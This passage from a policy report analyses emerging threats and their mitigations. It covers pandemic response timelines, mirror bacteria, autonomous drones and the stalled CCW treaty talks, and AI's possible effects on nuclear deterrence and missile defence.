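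The repair also works only at companies that screen and have installed it. A buyer refused by one company can look for another that does not screen. Much screening is voluntary, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, argues that the five Claude cases expose gaps in screening and in American rules on risky research.

### From the first patients to a vaccine

Once a disease is spreading, protection usually depends on a series of steps, each of which requires the one before. Doctors have to notice the outbreak, and laboratories have to read the pathogen's genetic code. Scientists can then design and test a vaccine while factories prepare to make it and health services prepare to deliver it. Covid-19 is the best benchmark for how long this takes, because no one has completed all of these steps faster for a new disease.

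| Step | Date | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| China reports a cluster of pneumonia cases | 31 December 2019 | −11 |
| Scientists publish the virus's sequence | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna settles on a vaccine design | 13 January | 2 |
| First volunteer receives it | 16 March | 65 |
| Large trials of two vaccines begin | 27 July | 198 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech announce the first large trial result | 9 November | 303 |
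| Britain authorises their vaccine | 2 December | 326 |

The 326 days end with the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. China and Russia had already approved other vaccines before large trials were complete.

Design took two days, so AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only two days. Human trials took most of the time, from day 65 to day 303. Researchers first had to find a safe dose, then enrol tens of thousands of volunteers, vaccinate some of them, and wait for enough of the others to fall ill. AI can help plan a trial and analyse the results, but the length of the wait depends on how fast the disease spreads among the volunteers.

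Production and delivery took longer still. Pfizer had planned to make 100 million doses in 2020 but halved the target because of supply problems. At the end of 2021, almost two years after scientists published the virus's sequence, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, leads much of the work. It wants scientists to develop and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak, so that they only have to modify one when a new disease appears. Trial sites, regulators and factories would also be ready in advance. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health*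 in 2024 that meeting the goal for Covid-19 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths.

The plan saves time by doing the slow work before an outbreak, which suits natural diseases from known families. It would help less against a pathogen designed to escape existing vaccines, or one unlike anything in the library.

### The first hundred days

Even a vaccine on day 100 would come late against a fast disease. If cases double every seven days, 100 days contain 14.3 doublings, and

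2^(100/7) ≈ 20,000

If infections double every seven days, a thousand on the first day become 20 million in about 100 days. Starting from a single case, infections would exceed the world's population after 33 doublings, or 231 days. A disease that kept up this pace would therefore run out of people to infect well before day 326.

Real epidemics slow down sooner because people become immune or change their behaviour. The calculation shows how much it helps to slow one deliberately. Suppose each infected person infects two others a week later, and a measure prevents some of those infections.

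| Infections prevented | Growth over 100 days | Infections in the latest week, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000-fold | 20 million |
| 10% | 4,400-fold | 4.4 million |
| 20% | 820-fold | 820,000 |
| 30% | 120-fold | 120,000 |
| 50% | None | 1,000 |

A measure that stops only three infections in ten reduces the total by more than 99 per cent, because the reduction compounds every week. Masks, cleaner air and germicidal light can all do this against an airborne disease before anyone has identified the pathogen, so they can be the main protection in the first months if people already have them. Earlier detection also compounds, because each week gained halves the number of infections when the response begins.

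Masks are the easiest protection to store. In January 2022 the American national stockpile held more than 750 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles. The government then gave 400 million to the public, leaving roughly one for each resident, too few for a hundred-day emergency. Reusable respirators last much longer and would suit workers who keep power, water and food supplies running, but few employers outside health care and heavy industry keep enough for such a crisis.

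Clean indoor air depends on millions of building owners. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American engineering society that writes ventilation standards, published a standard for controlling airborne infection. It sets how much clean air a room needs per person during an outbreak, whether that air is brought in from outside, filtered or disinfected. Owners do not have to follow it unless a local code or contract requires it.

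Hospitals have used ultraviolet light against tuberculosis for decades, usually near the ceiling and away from people's eyes. Far-ultraviolet lamps could treat the air people breathe. In an experiment published in 2022, they removed about 98 per cent of airborne bacteria from a room-sized chamber within five minutes. Far fewer studies have measured the effect on infections. A trial of conventional ultraviolet units in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found at most a modest reduction, perhaps because residents also infect each other in rooms without lamps. Far-ultraviolet lamps are still rare in ordinary buildings.

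Sewage can reveal an outbreak before patients reach a doctor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention receives samples from more than a thousand sites, but most laboratories test only for known diseases, such as Covid-19 and influenza. To find an engineered pathogen, they would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for any sequence that is becoming more common. SecureBio and its partners were doing this at about two dozen American sites in 2025. This sequencing costs more than testing for known diseases, and it can detect an outbreak only after many people in a city have been infected.

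Someone still has to buy all this equipment, however fast research goes. An attacker can design a pathogen to resist a particular vaccine, but it is much harder to design one that passes through a good filter.

### Mirror bacteria

Some dangers would be very hard to defend against even with all this in place, and scientists have tried to prevent the creation of one of them, mirror bacteria. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms build their proteins from the left-handed kind. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might hardly respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either.

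In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and could spread irreversibly through the environment. Some of them had once hoped to build a mirror cell themselves. The group thought this was at least ten years away and would require a large investment. They recommended that nobody try to build one and that funders not pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe.

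Institutions responded fairly quickly. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester hosted international meetings on the question in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Researchers still disagree about where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A halt that covered too many components would block that work, while one that covered too few might leave researchers only a short step from making a complete cell.

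Conditions are unusually good for restraint on mirror organisms. Scientists would give up little, because they can make mirror medicines without mirror organisms, and an army could not confine the harm to its enemy. Early bans on other weapons have held in similar circumstances. But the restraint depends mostly on funders and scientists' own judgement, which give other countries no way to check for secret work. The ten-year estimate also dates from 2024. If AI made the laboratory work even three times faster, little more than three years would remain to turn a recommendation into a rule.

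## Drone swarms and autonomous weapons

Biologists could turn against mirror bacteria partly because no army wanted them, but armies want drones. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range attack drones and decoys at Ukraine in 2025, and both armies used far more small ones near the front. Software now does part of the pilot's work. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Governments are therefore discussing limits on these weapons while their own forces are starting to buy them.

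### What armies have used so far

In a true swarm, the drones exchange information and divide the work. One searches while others attack, and another takes over if the searcher crashes. People often call any large group of drones a swarm, even when the drones don't coordinate in this way. The hundreds of Shahed drones that Russia may launch in one night mostly fly to coordinates set before take-off, and small attack drones usually have one pilot each. If half the drones in such a group crash, the rest carry on as before.

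Russia and Ukraine both routinely use drones that steer themselves for the last part of the flight, but a person still chooses the target.

There is less evidence of drones choosing their own targets. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and that the drones were programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not show that any drone had picked a target by itself. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses an onboard computer to search for and select targets. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, cites activists who have reason to stress the danger but say that armies have used drones that strike on their own in select instances and have not deployed them widely.

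Coordinated groups of drones have also been used in combat on a small scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred missions, usually with one scout drone and two bombers. After a person approved the attack, the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes with each other. Three drones that share a task fit the definition of a swarm, though most people imagine swarms of thousands.

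Some claims about "AI weapons" concern systems other than autonomous weapons. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, distinguishes a system that helps an officer find targets from a weapon that attacks without further approval.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Prices vary from source to source, and many come from manufacturers or warring governments. These are typical figures from 2025 and early 2026.

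| Weapon | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Small piloted attack drone | $400 to $1,000 |
| Shahed-type long-range drone | $20,000 to $70,000 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | $4 million |
| AIM-120 missile, fired from aircraft or the ground | $1 million |
| Laser-guided rocket | $25,000 to $35,000 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000 to $5,000 |
| Burst from an anti-aircraft gun | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars |
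| Jamming or a laser shot | A few dollars or less, once someone has bought the equipment |

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, put the price of a Shahed at about $35,000. If one Patriot missile destroys one such drone, the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is

4,000,000 / 35,000 ≈ 114

Supply is an even tighter limit. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 of these missiles in 2025, about one for every eighty drones that Russia launched at Ukraine that year.

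Interceptor drones reverse the ratio. They are small, fast aircraft that ram a Shahed or explode beside it. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported about 6,300 interceptor flights in February 2026 and more than 1,500 drones destroyed, or roughly 4.2 flights for each success. At $3,000 per interceptor, the ratio is

(4.2 × 3,000) / 35,000 = 0.36

This leaves out crews and radars, and some of the destroyed drones were cheaper than a Shahed. But some interceptors can land and fly again if they find no target.

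Some drones get through cheap defences. In most months of 2025 the Ukrainian air force reported stopping roughly 80 to 90 per cent of Russia's long-range drones, a count that includes jammed drones and unarmed decoys. On the night of 7 September 2025 Russia launched 810 drones, and the air force reported stopping 747.

Interception rates in the Middle East were higher. Israel reported stopping more than 99 per cent of the roughly 1,000 drones that Iran sent in June 2025. In the first two days of the 2026 war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates counted 541 Iranian drones and said it had intercepted 506, or 94 per cent. Geography probably explains some of the difference between the two countries. A Shahed takes hours to reach Israel and crosses countries where fighter aircraft can intercept it, but it can cross the Persian Gulf much faster.

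Lasers cost the least per shot, and Israel received its first full-size one, Iron Beam, at the end of 2025. But a laser has a range of only about ten kilometres, though guns have an even shorter one. It also works badly in cloud or dust and must hold its beam on one target at a time.

### How quickly each side responds

Ukraine at first shot down many Shaheds with machine guns on pickup trucks and sent others off course with false satellite signals. Russia responded by flying the drones two or three kilometres up, out of reach of the machine guns, and by mixing in cheap decoys. It also made the drones harder to jam by increasing the number of receiving elements in their antennas from four to eight and eventually sixteen.

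Ukraine then turned to interceptor drones. It had few at the start of 2025, but by January 2026 its government reported deliveries of about 1,500 a day. Meanwhile, Russia had begun using jet-powered Shaheds that can outrun many interceptors. In January 2026 Ukraine also found that Russian crews were steering drones through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and within weeks SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals.

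Each of these changes took weeks or months. Jamming has also given both armies a strong reason to want autonomous drones, because a drone that needs no radio link is much harder to jam.

### Do drones favour attack?

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a drone swarm costs much less than protection against it. That is true if the defender relies on Patriot missiles, but based on the interceptor figures, protection seems to cost less than the swarm. Neither cost comparison accounts for the attacker's ability to choose where to strike.

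Suppose a country has 20 areas to protect and cannot move interceptors between them in time. The attacker spends $17.5 million to send 500 Shaheds at one area. Destroying them takes $6.3 million of interceptors, but the defender needs that stock in all 20 areas, so it has to spend $126 million before the first raid. Before each later raid, it only has to replace the interceptors it used. If the raids stay the same size, the defender's total spending falls below the attacker's by the eleventh raid. Drones would therefore favour the attacker in a short war or against an unprepared country, and the defender in a long war.

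Drones favour the attacker in strikes on cities and power stations, but they have made it harder to capture ground. Small drones can spot and hit almost any vehicle within 10 to 20 kilometres of the front, so neither army can easily gather troops for an assault. The Institute for the Study of War, an American group that maps the fighting, calculated that Russia took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025.

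Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* gives a reason to be careful with larger predictions. He compared expectations of several Russian missiles and glide bombs with their performance in Ukraine and found that analysts had overestimated or underestimated every one. After a weapon's first use, people tended to stop seeing it as revolutionary or obsolete and start treating it as a normal part of war. Tracy did not study drones, and he accepts that some weapons, such as nuclear bombs, do not follow this pattern.

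### A lethal drone for every person

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains a much more extreme projection. An insect-sized drone might take up 16 cubic centimetres, the volume of a cube with sides of 2.5 centimetres. Ten billion of them, more than one for each person alive, would fill

10,000,000,000 × 16 cm³ = 160,000 m³

or about one large aircraft hangar. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that the drones would fit in the hangar.

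If the drones were as dense as water, each would weigh 16 grams and all ten billion would weigh 160,000 tonnes. An aircraft that carries 100 tonnes would need 1,600 flights to move them. Someone would then have to release them close to their victims, because small batteries hold little energy. The first version of the Black Hornet, a surveillance helicopter that British troops flew in Afghanistan, weighed about 16 grams and could fly for around 25 minutes. At five metres a second it could cover 7.5 kilometres in still air, carrying a camera but no explosive.

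Guiding the drones would also be difficult. Each one would have to recognise a person, avoid attacking someone another drone had already killed, cope with wind, and get past doors and windows. Most people spend most of their time indoors, so closed windows and fine mesh would stop many of the drones.

These obstacles matter less to an attacker with a smaller aim. Ten million such drones, a thousandth of the ten billion total, would weigh 160 tonnes and fit in six or seven shipping containers. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries deep inside Russia, which showed that an attacker can bring drones close to a target unnoticed. Better batteries and onboard AI would make a massacre in one city possible, without any new scientific principle, long before anyone could threaten the whole world.

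### Thirteen years of talks

The members of the CCW, the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers, agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use.

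Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, would ban autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to Edwards. A gun that automatically shoots down missiles could remain legal under such a rule.

Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of treaty negotiations and a draft in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. The United States instead proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text.

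On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to move on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution asked for negotiations on an "instrument", a word that can also mean a voluntary code. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules, but its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that only 98 had backed them at the conference by its midpoint. Support for negotiations also did not always mean support for a binding result. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists France and Germany among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October. By the end of the conference, both were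 arguing for a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority then made a series of concessions. He writes for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, but his account of the drafts is detailed. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", which later became an instrument with "binding and non-binding" parts. At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. In the final text, the conference asks the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

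Russia was the most determined opponent of a binding treaty. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States also opposed one, but diplomats told the Guardian that its delegates were looking for a compromise while Russia's were stalling.

Bot Mutiny reports that China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to consider one, but this may commit it to little. In a 2022 paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that no human can stop after launch and that learn to exceed their makers' expectations, among other features. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a ban based on that description would not cover ordinary autonomous drones.

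The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the talks, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The experts now have a date and a text to produce, but any member can still block that text or insist that it be non-binding.

Even if states agreed on a protocol, it would take time to apply. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states accept it, and the laser protocol took effect almost three years after it was adopted. A protocol agreed in late 2028 might apply from 2030 or 2031, at least ten years after the attacks in Libya. That would be shorter than the 16-year median lag for earlier weapons, but Russia and Ukraine could change their drones dozens of times before then.

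### The case against a ban

In a paper on 4 November, which Edwards summarises, the United States objected that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate. It also argued that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that joined it, and that governments could adopt and update voluntary rules more quickly.

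Delay does not seem to come mainly from rules being legally binding. The CCW's guiding principles are voluntary, and members have not updated them since 2019. Still, the argument that voluntary rules can be updated faster has some force when weapons change every few months.

The paper also argues that autonomy can protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. This is plausible for a drone that stays on the vehicle its pilot chose when jamming might otherwise send it into a house, but much less certain for one that decides by itself who is a soldier. The Red Cross warns that such weapons can be unpredictable, and existing law does not specify how much control a person must keep over them.

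A stronger objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. A software update can make a piloted drone autonomous, and no satellite could detect the change. Limiting use instead of possession would not fully solve this, because a government accused of breaking the rule could claim that an operator had approved the strike.

A broad ban could also weaken defences. Since the 1980s, ships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and a country facing hundreds of drones at once may not have enough pilots for its interceptors. This is a better reason to limit a ban to weapons that target people, as Türk proposes, than to have no ban.

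Delay may make even that narrower rule harder to get if, as Tracy argues, armies and governments come to accept weapons by using them. He notes that in 1922, negotiators who had experience of poison gas considered it similar to older ways of fighting. But states banned its use three years later, so a weapon that seems normal can still become unacceptable.

### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. One possibility is the General Assembly, which can open negotiations and adopt a treaty by majority vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a consensus conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, and the General Assembly approved it within a week by 154 votes to 3. But a vote does not bind a country that refuses to join. Russia never signed that treaty, and the United States signed but did not ratify it.

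A group of willing states could also negotiate outside the United Nations, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. If talks began in January 2027, a text could be ready by spring 2028, the same year as the CCW experts' instrument.

Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join such a treaty, so it would not cover many of the most advanced autonomous weapons. It could still stop its members from buying those weapons and establish a definition for later agreements. Countries close to Russia would be the hardest to persuade to join. Ukraine supported a new protocol in the CCW, where any agreement would need Russia's consent, but it might not accept limits on its own drones in a treaty that Russia had refused to join.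 Five of Russia's neighbours have already decided to leave the landmine ban for a similar reason.

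## Finding and destroying an opponent's nuclear forces

No country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack, so the nuclear powers have relied instead on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first attack. A new way to find, destroy or block the retaliating weapons would remove this protection, even if nobody improved the bomb. Attacks on an opponent's weapons rather than its cities are called counterforce.

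### How weapons survive a first attack

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. A silo is a reinforced underground launch tube, and only a direct hit or something close to it will destroy it. Submarines hide in the ocean, and Russia and China also move missiles around on large lorries. Britain relies on submarines alone. Having many weapons helps because an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them at once, and a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

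Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that the computer revolution has weakened both hardening and hiding. Missiles now land much closer to their targets, and sensors can find weapons that used to stay hidden. A standard formula shows how much accuracy matters:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

Suppose a warhead can destroy a silo if it explodes within 152 metres of it, and half of such warheads land within 100 metres of their target. Each warhead then has about a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo. If half land within 50 metres instead, the chance rises to 0.998. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the miss distance raises the chance as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

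Better accuracy could also let an attacker use smaller bombs. Pimpale (2026) estimates in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that precise, low-yield warheads could cut deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which leaders might find easier to accept.

Lieber and Press think some arsenals are more exposed than others. In an earlier article (2016), they wrote that mutual destruction may describe some nuclear relationships but not others. North Korea, with a small arsenal and no established submarine patrols, has much more to fear than Russia.

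### The chance of destroying everything

Suppose that each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its silo. If an attacker sends two, and they succeed or fail independently, the silo survives only when both fail:

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

Against 100 silos, four survive on average. The chance that none survives is

0.96^100 ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 per cent. If the attacker can raise the chance for each silo to 0.999, the chance of destroying all of them is about 90 per cent.

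That figure covers only the silos and assumes that failures are independent. A wrong estimate of the silos' strength, or a fault in the fuse design that all the warheads share, could make the whole attack fail. The attacker also has to find and destroy mobile weapons. The next table adds invented but generous figures for these problems.

| What has to go right | Chance | Chance that everything so far goes right |
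|---|---|---|
| All 100 silos destroyed, at 0.999 each | 90% | 90% |
| No fault shared by the attacking missiles | 95% | 86% |
| All 20 mobile launchers destroyed, at 0.95 each | 36% | 31% |
| All four submarines at sea destroyed, at 0.9 each | 66% | 20% |

Even this 20 per cent chance depends on the attacker knowing how many launchers exist. If there are 21 and the attacker has listed only 20, the real chance is close to zero, and its calculations will not reveal the mistake. The attacker also cannot rehearse the attack.

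In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, describes two views on whether destroying only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal is worthwhile. Most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the rest would still devastate the United States. American governments have long planned to limit the damage anyway, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On the second view, a country can benefit from being able to destroy some of its rival's nuclear weapons long before it can destroy them all.

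### Tracking mobile launchers

AI suits this search well because satellites, aircraft and listening stations already collect more data than analysts can read, and parades in Beijing provide clear pictures of the launchers for training software. The software only has to shrink the area that the attacker must bombard, not give an exact position.

The area an attacker must strike to destroy a mobile launcher depends on how far the launcher can travel before a warhead arrives. At 60 kilometres an hour, a launcher can be up to 10 kilometres from where it was last seen after ten minutes. If each warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, covering that circle takes at least 11 warheads. After 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China, it takes at least 100. An attacker would therefore want to fire from nearby submarines or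 correct its missiles' aim in flight. Pimpale says submarines could hit targets 2,000 kilometres away in about ten minutes.

Mobile missile launchers have cheap countermeasures against tracking. If a launcher drives twice as fast, an opponent that loses sight of it must search an area four times as large, though accidents become more likely. Crews can hide under bridges and nets or send out decoys, and in a crisis a government could attack the satellites watching the launchers. AI can also help design the concealment and decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports the view of Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher, that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and so help deterrence hold.

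### Detecting submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and it bends and scatters. Modern submarines are very quiet, and growing shipping traffic makes the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI could combine signs of a submarine that are too faint to use alone, such as sounds, small magnetic disturbances and surface traces of a wake. Pimpale proposes large groups of radar satellites to detect wakes and laser satellites to search below the surface, with underwater drones to follow whatever they find. He writes that lasers can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface, which seems optimistic. If clear water removes 3 per cent of the light per metre, only about five millionths of it would remain after the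 400-metre round trip. In murkier water that removes 10 per cent per metre, less than a billionth of a billionth would remain. AI can separate a weak signal from noise, but only if enough light returns to produce a signal.

Underwater drones avoid this problem by getting close, but most have little endurance and cannot easily communicate without revealing their position. Submarines can respond by moving slowly, which weakens the wake, or by releasing decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russian and Chinese submarines can also stay near home, where their own navies can attack intruding drones. Winter-Levy cites an assessment by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

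Nuclear forces have gone through at least one period of vulnerability. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could track Soviet submarines better than most people realised. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union adapted slowly, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once.

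### Interfering with command systems

An attacker might instead block the order to retaliate. The American system for controlling nuclear weapons has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers software attacks on such systems the most plausible way for AI to matter, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but expects AI to find flaws that could delay or confuse it.

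Even a delay could help an attacker who needs a few more minutes to find submarines and launchers. But the attacker could not test its software on the real network, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a war. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, too deep for a nuclear weapon to destroy reliably. Even cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead.

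### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defence is most useful to a country that strikes first. In the earlier example, an attack with two warheads per silo had a 1.7 per cent chance of destroying every silo. If a defence then stopped nine in ten of the surviving missiles, the chance that none got through would rise to about 67 per cent. A rival may therefore fear a defence even if it would fail against a full attack.

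Stopping nine in ten warheads would be very hard. The defender has less than half an hour, and in space a light decoy travels on the same path as a real warhead. Machine learning could help tell them apart, but it has to be trained on examples, and a rival can disguise its tests to mislead the software.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile before it releases its decoys, but they would have to reach it during the three to five minutes that its engines burn. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so at any moment nearly all the interceptors are too far away to reach the missile in time. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calculated that engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Each satellite would cost $22 million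 and last five years.

The first set of satellites alone would cost about $170 billion, or $17 billion for each of the ten missiles. If a rival can add a missile for $100 million, the defender pays roughly 170 times as much.

A rival can also make its missiles burn faster. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) identifies burn time as a key factor in how many interceptors a defender needs. If the defender needs a minute to react, an interceptor has three minutes to reach a missile that burns for four. If the missile burns for only three minutes, the interceptor has two and can cover less than half the area, so the defender needs more than twice as many satellites.

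Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could lower these costs by making military hardware ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI, while its rivals' costs stay the same. His evidence includes the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. Eliminating all of that spending would make their products two to three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by 70 to 80 per cent, and much of the production budget pays for materials, parts and technicians. Pimpale replies that parts would become cheaper too. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

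Even a tenfold cut in the defender's costs would leave it paying 17 times as much as the attacker in the example. The lead in AI would also have to last for the years it takes to launch thousands of satellites. If a rival's AI were only months behind, the rival's costs would soon fall too.

### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build such a shield. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of all kinds, which he later named Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a more modest plan in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The programme is to link existing systems by 2028 to protect against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". Newer technologies would follow by 2035.

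Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein estimates that his programme will cost $185 billion over ten years. The CBO estimated that a system that does everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, and concluded that Russia or China could still overwhelm it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

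Congress provided nearly $25 billion for Golden Dome in 2025, but funding for 2027 is uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that senators want to add $9.4 billion to the regular budget and to see an independent cost estimate. On 23 November the White House asked for $5 billion in a stopgap bill, saying production could not continue without it (Smith, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*, 2026).

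Russia and China called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. That October, Russia announced tests of two nuclear-powered weapons that avoid missile defences: a cruise missile and Poseidon, a torpedo meant to cross an ocean. China is adding warheads quickly. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cites a Pentagon projection that it will have at least 1,500 by 2035.

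American policy may not be the main cause of these programmes. The American think tank NIPP (2024) argues that Russia and China were expanding their arsenals well before the United States began its current modernisation. That weakens the case for blaming Golden Dome, but Russia and China may have been reacting to decades of earlier American improvements in missile defence and warhead accuracy.

### Why fear can do the damage first

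Unlike most of the weapons in this report, a technology that threatens second-strike capability can do harm before it exists, because a state that expects to lose that capability has reasons to act while it still can. It might attack its rival's satellites or data centres, or even start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think such a war is most plausible if the leading state cannot convincingly promise not to use its advantage to dominate others. Pimpale adds that sabotage would work only before the lead became too large, which would push a worried government to act early.

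A less drastic response is launch on warning, or firing when sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands. This protects silo-based missiles well, but it leaves leaders only minutes to notice a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it an error, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Horowitz (2026) concludes that states are less likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed when they are more confident in their second strike. A country that reduces its rival's confidence may therefore increase its own risk of being attacked by mistake.

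Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. Other states would have plenty of warning of some advances, since nobody could secretly launch 7,800 interceptors or fill an ocean with sensors, but almost none of better software for reading existing satellite images. A state's mobile launchers could therefore become vulnerable without its knowledge, or it could wrongly believe they were vulnerable.

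A disarming strike is possible only once every part of it works, so it has to wait for the part that takes longest to develop. For an attack on Russia, that is probably submarine tracking or missile defence, both of which need years of visible construction. This is a strong reason to agree with Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani that deterrence is likely to hold. They also point out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it had a nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, though it had few bombs and could not have been sure of winning quickly.

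But Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the efforts to preserve deterrence to be costly and dangerous. Governments might build more warheads, or let lower-ranking officers launch them in case an attack cuts off their leaders. Generous and colleagues instead suggest preparing several kinds of retaliatory weapon, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all. The United States has already developed some weapons of this kind but chose not to deploy them. Generous and colleagues admit that this approach could also start an arms race.

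### Limits that could help

Governments could keep sensors, drones and attack submarines out of agreed areas where a country's nuclear-armed submarines patrol. That country could police the area itself, so it would not need to send inspectors abroad. Navies would object because they also track submarines to protect their ships in a conventional war. It would also be hard to tell an underwater drone that hunts submarines from one that maps the seabed.

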